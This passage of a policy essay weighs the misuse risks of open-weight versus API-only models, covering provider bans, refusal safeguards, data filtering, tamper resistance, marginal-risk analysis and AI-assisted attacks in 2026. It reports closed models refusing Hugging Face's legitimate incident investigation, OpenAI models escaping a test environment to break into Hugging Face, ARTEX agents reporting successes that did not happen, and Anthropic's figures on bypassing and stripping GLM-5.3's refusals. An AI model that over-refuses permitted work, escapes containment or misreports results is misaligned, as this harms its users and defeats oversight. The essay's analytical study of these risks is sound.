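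Withdrawing a model ends both misuse and legitimate use of it through the provider's service. This may achieve little if a similar model remains available. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, for example, the bird flu researcher switched to Haiku 4.5 and carried on. Withdrawal is more useful when a model has a dangerous ability that the alternatives lack.

### Detected and undetected misuse

Threat reports prove that providers can stop some serious operations, but cannot show what share of misuse they stop. A company that bans 800 malicious accounts may have missed 50 others or 50,000. Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were notable or new, and says they "aren't typical misuse". The same is probably true of the cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), which described an extortion campaign, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with basic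 coding skills who sold ransomware written with Claude.

Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of their study. They think users were asking for more dangerous help, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

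Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos. The only misuse it reported on models of that class was one case of distillation, in which someone used Claude's answers to train another model. It says the additional safeguards on these models greatly reduce what hackers can do with them. That is plausible, especially since blocked users in other cases moved to weaker models. But Anthropic would also have found no hacking if the most capable attackers had avoided detection. It also has a commercial interest in showing that its controls work, although a company concerned only with its image would probably not have published so many examples of them failing.

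### An API without refusals

A company can run an API with hardly any of these controls. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 in 2026 through the API of its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai. The Next Web reported that the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve peaceful or harmful purposes. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking tests on it.

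Z.ai could have put classifiers on its own service even though it also publishes the weights of GLM-5.2, so the open release does not explain the result. The company has published no safety framework for the model. SaferAI's test shows only what happened at the moment of the request, not whether Z.ai keeps logs or closes accounts afterwards.

The model itself has some refusal training. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 therefore seems to react more to stated bad intentions than to how dangerous the task is. This could explain why SaferAI saw no refusals,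 if its tasks did not state a bad purpose.

CAISI's tests of American models show that many refusals can come from safeguards in the service around a model. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with their system-level safeguards switched off, because refusals would otherwise have interfered with measuring the models' full abilities. Customers get the versions with the safeguards on. It is hard to predict what a model will refuse just from knowing that it is API-only, because that depends on which safeguards the provider has chosen to install.

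### When safeguards block defenders

Strict safeguards can also hinder people responding to an attack, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. An autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and stolen internal passwords and keys. Investigators wanted to use language models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs, but the work required submitting large amounts of real attack code, which the providers' safeguards blocked. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

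Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The investigators used the model for an analysis that would normally have taken days, and finished in hours. The attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, also never left the company's systems.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that a group of its own closed models had carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face during an evaluation, after escaping from their test environment. Account checks, regional limits and bans are meant to control customers, and no customer was involved. Keeping the models' weights private did not protect Hugging Face from a failure inside OpenAI.

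The refusals are a real example of the false alarms in the invented calculation, and they affected the sort of user who repeatedly sets off a classifier. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) uses the case to argue that the safeguards on closed models can themselves create security problems. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar complaint, citing a report that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that this was one developer's claim and not a systematic test. Hugging Face, which earns its money from open models, was more restrained, saying that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

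One breach can show that over-refusal can hinder defenders, but not how often it does. Providers could publish how many blocked requests later turned out to be legitimate, so that others could compare that number with the number of attacks stopped. Anthropic has a programme that gives verified defenders more freedom to do security work. A company responding to a break-in has little time to apply, so Hugging Face advises others to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to test it before they need it.

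## What happens to safeguards once the weights are public?

When Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, Z.ai could neither see nor block the investigators' work. It would be equally unable to see or block an attacker running a copy of the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), stresses that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, patch the model or withdraw it.

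The developer can still publish a corrected version, but unlike an API patch, it reaches only the people who install it. Someone who uses the old version for break-ins has good reason to keep it.

Two protections remain once the weights are public. The model may have learned to refuse harmful requests, and it may lack the knowledge to fulfil them. Refusals are much easier to undo. Refusal training mostly affects when the model uses an ability, so a model that declines to write a working attack can usually still write one, and a person who removes the refusals doesn't have to teach it anything. If the knowledge is missing, that person has to find the material and train the model on it.

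Safeguards can also disappear by accident, because even harmless fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that standard tests often miss the change. A company that adapts an open-weight model to answer customers' emails could make it less safe without knowing.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

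The most detailed recent evidence concerns GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face used. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026 and published the weights about two weeks later, after further safety work. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 29 September 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of how well the model could attack software and how easily a user could get past its refusals. The paper compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders five months earlier because of its hacking ability.

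One test, ExploitBench, measured whether a model could turn known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into complete exploits, meaning attacks that work from beginning to end. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

A harder test had 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, each requiring the model to take full control of what a program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of them and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on none, which Anthropic took as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. Four successes are thin evidence alone, but Anthropic's researchers also tried the model on current software. In one session, GLM-5.3 worked on a popular browser for a day with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several unknown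 flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash also built a working attack from two publicly known flaws. The run took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices.

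GLM-5.3 refused when Anthropic's team directly asked it to carry out a malicious attack. The team then tried three simple ways around the refusals in a simulated environment, running each one 50 times. The model went along with the attack in 64%, 92% and 100% of runs. None of the three worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) shows that this contrast combines two advantages. The technique that worked 64% of the time needs no special access, and Claude refused when Anthropic tried it. The other two need more control than Anthropic's API gives users, so nobody outside the company could use them on Claude. The 64% result therefore shows a weakness in Z.ai's refusal training, which another developer of open-weight models might avoid. The 100% result is a more general problem, because it came from a copy whose weights the team had altered,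 and anyone who downloads a model's weights can alter them.

Making that copy took about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı* ("Anthropic warned about the Chinese AI GLM-5.3") adds that the researchers had no previous experience with the technique. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. Before the change, the model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. Afterwards it refused about 2% and 3% of such requests in two standard test sets and 12% in a third, and it answered science questions as well as before.

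Most people who want such a copy won't have to pay even $1,200, because they can use one that someone else has made. Several developers put altered versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release. Running the model is a bigger obstacle, since its weights fill 141 files and need data-centre hardware, but anyone can rent that hardware by the hour.

The simulated tests measured whether GLM-5.3 would take part in an attack, not whether the attack would have succeeded against a defended network. Still, a model that can build exploits and almost never refuses is useful to an attacker, and Anthropic's figures leave little doubt that GLM-5.3 can be turned into such a model cheaply.

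### Anthropic's interest and Z.ai's case

Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 is a cheap alternative. Anthropic's study ends with a call for governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Vonk, who generally favours running models locally, remarks that such a call can be both sincere and convenient. The findings have some support from outside Anthropic, since CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. Outsiders can also download GLM-5.3 and repeat Anthropic's tests on it, which they can't do with Mythos Preview.

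Z.ai had described its safeguards in August, before Anthropic published the study. According to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It planned to reserve the most sensitive security functions for verified users. Of these protections, only the training is part of the weights, and it is hard to see how a company could reserve an ability for verified users once anyone can download the model.

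Z.ai also argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, rather than leaving control of them to a few closed-model providers. It offered some evidence that defenders benefit. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* ("GLM-5.3 challenges the big names of AI") reports Z.ai's figure of 2,436 vulnerabilities found in 269 real software projects, 1,097 of them medium or high severity. Anthropic also acknowledges that the model's abilities can help people secure their systems.

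The companies disagree most directly about the safeguards. Anthropic wrote that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards", while Z.ai said it had spent two weeks strengthening them. Vonk thinks both can be true, because the safeguards Z.ai added could be removed. In a Hugging Face thread titled *More refusals than 5.2*, a user who likes GLM-5.3 complains that it refuses more often than its predecessor, which supports Z.ai's claim that it did some work on the safeguards. If that experience is typical, the extra refusals mainly inconvenience people who use the official version, since anyone planning an attack can use an altered one.

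### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Since refusals are so easy to remove, some researchers have tried to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon.

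The filter worked in two stages. A list of technical terms first picked out documents that might be relevant, and a classifier then selected which of those to remove. Because most text went through only the fast first stage, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about the dangerous material and no worse on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights) and 300 million tokens, roughly the length of 2,500 books. Earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training, had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps.

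A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone includes it in the request or connects the model to a search engine, a weakness that *Deep Ignorance* also measured. The protection therefore depends partly on how hard that information is to find. The experiment also used small models and questions that are only a proxy for real weapons work. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it has learned.

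Filters also make mistakes, and with trillions of words of training data, even a low error rate lets through a lot of text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a project with Anthropic, tested a method that tolerates such mistakes better. The researchers reserved some of the model's weights for one subject. Text labelled as being on that subject could change only the reserved weights, which the researchers deleted after training. Unlabelled text on the same subject tended to affect the reserved weights as well, so deleting them also removed much of what the model had learned from that text.

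One test used the method to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, the method struck a better balance between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering did. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did with a method that tries to make an already trained model forget.

Anthropic and AE Studio, a company that does AI safety research, worked on modular training of this general kind in 2026. Its commercial appeal is that one expensive training run could produce two models, whereas filtering would require training each separately. The developer could publish the version without the dangerous module and offer the complete version to vetted customers through an API. If the complete version leaked, the separation would no longer protect anything, so the developer would have to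 guard those weights as carefully as any closed model's.

### Why filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity

Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon concerns particular organisms, particular changes to them, and laboratory procedures that appear in a fairly small number of specialised papers. A developer can remove those papers from the training data and still have a model that explains photosynthesis, helps with homework and writes software. Some legitimate virologists would find the model less useful, but most customers would not notice the difference.

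Hacking skills overlap much more with the skills customers want. To find a security flaw in a program, a model has to read code closely, work out what it does with unexpected input, and test its guesses, just as a programmer does when fixing an ordinary bug. A developer could remove articles about famous attacks and collections of working exploits from the training data, but removing enough code to prevent a model from finding new flaws would also make it a poor programming assistant.

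GLM-5.3 gives some support to the idea that training a model to program can also make it better at building exploits. According to IlSoftware.it, Z.ai kept the base of GLM-5.2 and focused the additional training on long tasks and on using tools to write software. The model's score on DeepSWE, a programming test, rose from 46.2 to 66.9, and it became much better at building exploits over the same period. Z.ai may also have trained it specifically on security work, so the two improvements may have different causes. But if programming practice alone accounts for even part of the improvement in building exploits, filtering security texts out of the original training data would not have prevented that part.

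I also expect that someone could fill a gap in a model's knowledge of hacking faster than an equally large gap in biology, though *Deep Ignorance* tested only biology. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so a model can practise on many programs and learn from the results, whereas checking a biological procedure requires a laboratory.

### Training a model to resist tampering

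Another approach leaves the knowledge in the model and tries to make the safeguards hard to remove. During training, the developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, measures how well the attack works, and adjusts the original weights to make the next attack less effective. Repeating this many times should produce weights that resist harmful fine-tuning but still allow ordinary fine-tuning.

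Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that models trained to resist tampering withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this defence and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that modest changes to the attack could defeat the defences, and warned that a weak safeguard is easily mistaken for a durable one.

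The developer has to prepare for attacks it hasn't seen, while attackers have the finished model and unlimited time. A failed attempt uses some computing power and alerts nobody. Attackers can also keep improving their methods after release, when the defence is fixed. Shevlane described such work in 2022 as an uphill struggle, and that still seems fair. Tamper resistance could be worth having if it raised the cost of an altered copy from thousands of dollars to millions, but published results are far from that, and a single success is enough if the attacker shares the copy.

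### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that expects its safeguards to fail can test how dangerous the model would be without them, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. To simulate a well-equipped attacker, the researchers fine-tuned versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. The biology version could also search the web, which matters because *Deep Ignorance* had shown that a model can make up for missing knowledge by looking things up.

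Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It might have slightly increased what people could do in biology with open-weight models, but it was not a substantial advance over existing ones. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o.

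OpenAI estimated what a determined person could do with the model's weights. That estimate is a less misleading basis for a release decision than a refusal rate, which can fall once someone alters the model. GLM-5.3, for example, refused more than 90% of harmful requests until Anthropic altered it.

The estimate depends on how closely the simulated attacker matches real ones. OpenAI's staff had more expertise and computing power than most criminals, so in 2025 they may have overestimated the danger from ordinary users. But the weights will still be public when better fine-tuning methods and tools exist, which OpenAI could not test. This approach also makes it harder to defend releasing stronger models. If Z.ai had judged GLM-5.3 by what it can do without refusals, it would have had to justify releasing a model that came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits.

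### Licence terms

Developers can also write limits into the licence. Meta's Llama licences prohibited military use. Özcan and colleagues point out that people allegedly used the models for Chinese military purposes anyway, and conclude that who can technically get the weights matters more than what the licence forbids.

To enforce a licence, a developer has to learn that someone has broken it, which is difficult without logs. It then has to identify the user, who may have got the weights from a third party, and bring a case in a country whose courts will hear it. A court would usually act only after the harm had been done.

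Licences work better on identifiable businesses with money to lose, and the terms for GLM-5.3 focus on such companies. IlSoftware.it reports that certain businesses offering the model as a service must undergo a security review by Z.ai if their combined revenue exceeds a set threshold. Reviewing large hosting companies is sensible because they can install classifiers, keep logs and close accounts across thousands of customers. A review could bring back some of the controls that were lost when Z.ai published the weights.

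It would do so only for people who use those hosts. The condition does not apply to small hosts below the threshold or to groups that rent their own GPUs. Z.ai's terms also vary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a 320-billion-parameter model that the company released under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that allows almost any use and requires no security review.

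## How much risk does releasing weights add?

Anthropic's tests showed that an attacker could spend a few thousand dollars to make GLM-5.3 assist with attacks. They did not show how many more attacks would succeed as a result, because the same attacker might otherwise use another open-weight model, a stolen API key or ordinary hacking software. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues call this difference marginal risk, which they define as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology already allow.

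### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year to misuse a language model. While the model is available only through an API, 100 of them succeed. If the developer publishes the weights, 400 succeed, so the release adds 300. But suppose a rival has already published a model that lets 350 attempts succeed. The release still takes the total to 400, but it adds only 50.

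| Invented example | Successes before the release | Successes after | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable open model exists | 100 | 400 | 300 |
| A rival's open model is already out | 350 | 400 | 50 |

The model is equally dangerous in both rows. Only the comparison has changed.

Real releases would also increase the number of attempts, because some people put off by account checks would try once they could download the model. If attempts rose to 1,500 and 40% still succeeded, there would be 600 successes, and a study that measured only the success rate would miss 200 of them.

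The comparison can also change after release. A provider that improves its classifiers might cut successes through its API from 100 to 50 while downloaded copies work as before, which would widen the gap to 350. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes the related point about DeepSeek's R1 that a comparison on the day of release is not enough to tell how much harm will follow.

### Small additions that add up

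Suppose six developers publish models one after another, each a little better than the last, and each release lets another 50 attempts succeed. Each developer can truthfully say its own release added little, but together the six releases raise the total from 100 to 400, as much as the single release in the first row of the table.

If two developers have equally capable models and each expects the other to publish, each can conclude that its own release will add no risk, and both publish. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that researchers should set this reasoning aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy, similarly warned in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*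 (2024) that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

Shevlane and Dafoe also want researchers to ignore what others have already published. That makes sense when writing a rule for every developer, since the rule could prevent the whole series of releases. For a single company, it seems to go too far. The company cannot withdraw a rival's model that people have already downloaded, so keeping its own weights private would prevent 50 successful attempts, not 300. A rival's planned release is different because the rival could still cancel it.

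### Six steps, applied to hacking

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating marginal risk for a real threat, adapted from how security specialists analyse threats to computer systems. One of their examples is the use of AI to find software flaws automatically.

1. Describe the threat precisely. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, since writing malware and finding flaws need separate analyses. The people looking for flaws could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
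2. Work out the existing risk. Attackers had automated tools long before language models. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program unusual inputs until it fails, and Metasploit is a free toolkit for testing attacks. An attacker needs only one flaw, whereas a defender has to deal with all of them.
3. List the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first and fix what they find. Companies also pay outsiders to report flaws, and use several layers of protection so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
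4. Look for evidence of added risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had successfully automated this work with an open model. They also doubted that API providers could reliably tell such misuse from ordinary programming.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk. Language models can improve fuzzers and explain suspicious code, and defenders know more about their own systems than attackers do.
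6. State the assumptions. In this case, defenders have to keep their lead in tools and invest in using them, and more capable models must not shift the balance sharply towards attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same method, they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model on photographs of a particular person, share the resulting model and run it on a phone, whereas a closed service could block requests for such images.

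The fourth step would give a different result for hacking today. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 sometimes took full control of a program, which GLM-5.2 had never done, so the new model added an ability. The tests don't measure how many successful attacks this would lead to, since an attacker would still have to find a target and get past its other defences.

The assumption about defenders has also weakened. The defenders Anthropic selected had Mythos Preview for about five months before anyone could download a similar model, but other defenders had no such lead.

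### The same steps for a biological weapon

Someone with some training in biology, but no experience with weapons, might want a model's help with growing a dangerous virus. Much of the necessary information is on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found language models did not significantly improve people's access to it. Information may not be the main obstacle. As NTIA pointed out, a person also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and the law prohibits such weapons.

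The estimate of added risk depends heavily on what an open model is compared with. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes a test that OpenAI used in August 2025 to measure practical laboratory knowledge and the ability to work out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model, and other open models did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. gpt-oss added almost nothing to what other open models already offered, but all of them together might add a good deal to what a search engine offers. The 2024 studies could not have tested models this capable.

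OpenAI gave comparisons with other models more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because it would be unable to intervene after release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compares versions of gpt-oss that OpenAI had fine-tuned for harm with three Chinese open models that it had not fine-tuned this way. The same fine-tuning might have made the Chinese models more dangerous too, so the comparison probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added.

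The most important assumption is that laboratory skill will remain a serious obstacle. Near-expert scores on a troubleshooting test are a reason to doubt it, although advising on why an experiment failed is easier than carrying one out. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but rightly warned against treating this as proof of safety.

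Few studies go through all six steps. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and judged six of them incomplete. The one on biological weapons did not establish the existing risk and gave no evidence that open models added to it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete studies are not necessarily wrong, but such studies can't show that a release increases the risk. In 2026, Casper and colleagues still considered the additional risk from open weights unclear, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

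Even a complete analysis of the risk would not settle whether to publish a model. Fifty more successful attempts might be acceptable if they were all spam campaigns, but hardly if one of them started an epidemic. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and cannot account for unforeseen dangers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the loss of innovation and liberty from restricting open models a greater risk at present than their misuse.

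### NTIA's conclusion in 2024, and what has changed

NTIA's 2024 report is the US government's best-known attempt to apply this reasoning to policy. President Biden ordered the report in October 2023, and the agency received 332 public comments. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from smaller models or other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from open models already in circulation.

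NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule it out permanently. It advised the government not to restrict them "at this time", but to monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting them later. It also recognised that, because researchers mostly study models that are already public, evidence for a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous weights had been released. It suggested watching the best closed models for early warning, since open ones were likely to match them within months or years.

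In January 2025 President Trump cancelled Biden's order, which was the legal basis for the NTIA report. Some of the report's factual claims are now out of date. NTIA wrote that no model, open or closed, gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than the internet did. By April 2026 Meta could not say that about Muse Spark with its safeguards removed.

NTIA expected phishing and similar deception to be the most significant additional hacking risk in the near term. It also thought hackers might not find it worth their time to rebuild their methods around open models. In June 2026 a security consultant told Axios that users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. Lawfare argued that freely available models had become extremely useful for attacks. It cited Kimi 2.5, which did well on structured security tasks against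 closed models only a month or two older, but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

NTIA's doubt about whether hackers would bother therefore looks less justified now, but the agency might still not recommend restrictions. Under its third test, a new model would have to add substantially to the risk from models people can already download, and each release makes that harder to show.

### Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

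Marginal risk also depends on what defenders do with the same model. When Shevlane and Dafoe studied this problem in 2020, people debating GPT-2 were borrowing many ideas from computer security. OpenAI had described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics drew on the same field to argue against secrecy.

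These ideas work well for software flaws. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it to millions of machines. Attackers might also have found the flaw on their own, so publishing it helps them less than it seems to.

Other weaknesses are much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The only complete solution was to replace the locks, one building at a time. Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice. The criminals exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no software update can change.

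Defence is even harder in biology. Some viruses, including HIV, have no vaccine, so publishing a way to make a dangerous pathogen may help attackers without giving defenders anything they can use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in July 2026 in reply to an open letter's claim that broad access favours defenders. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

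This is a prediction about future models, and Amodei wants to settle it by testing models before release. Such tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how long a country would take to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, which matters just as much to his argument.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought publishing a discovery would most help people who could use it but could not have made it themselves. With model weights, this means people who can run a large model but can't afford to train one. A major intelligence service may gain little because it has alternatives, and a beginner may be unable to set up the server. Among defenders, similarly, large technology companies can build or buy what they need, so the gains go mainly to the small security teams and open-source developers whom Z.ai said it wanted to help. The dispute is therefore partly about whether these defenders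 or moderately skilled attackers would make better use of the same model.

A language model is also more useful for defence than some other kinds of dangerous knowledge. In Shevlane and Dafoe's example, the design of a uranium-enrichment centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. But a model that can find a software flaw can often help to fix it, which makes software the most favourable case for openness. Someone still has to check the fix and every user has to install it, and until then attackers can target users who have not installed it.

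### Attacks in 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers used AI agents built for penetration testing, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses. They combined these agents with cheap, capable open models or with API access from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* ("United Kingdom records rise in AI-driven cyberattacks since September"). Some attacks made services unavailable and others broke into systems.

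In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC considered it almost certain that most hacking groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models, and that only the most capable states could go further.

The attackers mostly exploited old problems. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* lists weak passwords and systems left exposed to the internet, and reports that attackers did not even need known, unpatched flaws. This weakens the optimistic comparison with software patches. An organisation could fix most of these problems, but it would have to find every forgotten server and badly chosen password.

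Many of the attacks used ARTEX, a free program that a Chinese engineer published in July 2026. It contains no language model. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, ARTEX gives a model tools, a shared record of what it has discovered and a planner that divides a break-in among several agents. The user can connect it to Claude, OpenAI's models, or any service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format.

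On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX. According to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026), some attackers had gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice, according to the alert as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), a strongly partisan article. The FBI attributed this to the models' ability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards when users described the work as penetration testing.

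The FBI issued a broader warning on 5 December that, since at least October, hackers had been using AI tools at various stages of attacks on critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement, with little human involvement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* connects the warning with recent break-ins at US agencies, including one at an unclassified CIA system. Officials reportedly suspect hackers linked to China who used ARTEX. The agencies have not confirmed this publicly, and China denies involvement.

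These reports are good evidence that criminals and states use open-weight models in real attacks. Kapoor and colleagues could not find such evidence in 2024. The reports are much weaker evidence of how many attacks happened because developers had released weights. Some of the harm comes from ARTEX. Its author removed it from GitHub on 8 October, but by then people had made more than 12,000 copies there. Even if every model were closed, attackers could still connect those copies to one through a stolen or resold account.

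An attacker who uses a DeepSeek model may not have downloaded it. DeepSeek also sells access through its own API, and ARTEX can connect to that as easily as to a copy on the attacker's machine. If the attacker used the API, the public weights played no direct part, and DeepSeek could have blocked the requests.

Many campaigns also mix open and closed models. The person who attacked South Korean financial institutions mainly used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but also ran Claude Code and Grok, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. A China-linked group that the security company CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in under two weeks. It relied mainly on DeepSeek and a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that all AI attacks come from Chinese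 models is therefore wrong.

Closed models already carry substantial risk. The users of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking had used AI for all 14 types of activity in a standard catalogue of attack methods. Google describes middlemen who register accounts automatically and abuse free trials to give attackers anonymous access to premium models. An estimate of the marginal risk from releasing weights has to subtract what attackers could have done with closed models.

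Any estimate of the added risk also has to allow for what a model costs to run. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, told The Straits Times in August (*China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*) that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. The firm had not seen any incidents involving Kimi K3, a more powerful open-weight model, and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run. A cheap model of moderate ability may therefore add more attacks than a much stronger one. AI-run attacks are also unreliable. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* cites research by the security company Check Point, which found that ARTEX's agents could run large campaigns for a few hundred dollars but still failed and reported successes that had not happened.

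Investigators could answer some of these questions with material they already collect. In the South Korean case, the attacker left prompts, session histories and ARTEX configuration files where anyone could read them. Such files should often show whether requests went to the attacker's own machine, a hosting company or a developer's API. If security companies published how many cases involved each, others could begin to estimate how many attacks depended on downloaded weights.

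## How long does withholding weights keep a capability out of general reach?

A developer that keeps its weights private controls how people use its own model, but it can't stop another developer from publishing the weights of an equally capable one. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates from 2026 fall between two and seven months. They differ because researchers test different abilities and use different start and end points to measure the lag.

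### Starting and stopping the clock

Raschka's comparison from December 2026 shows the usual method for measuring the lag between closed and open models. It uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, to put models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to score at least that much was Claude Fable 5.1, so Raschka counted the days from its release. The lag was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights, and 93 days on 3 December.

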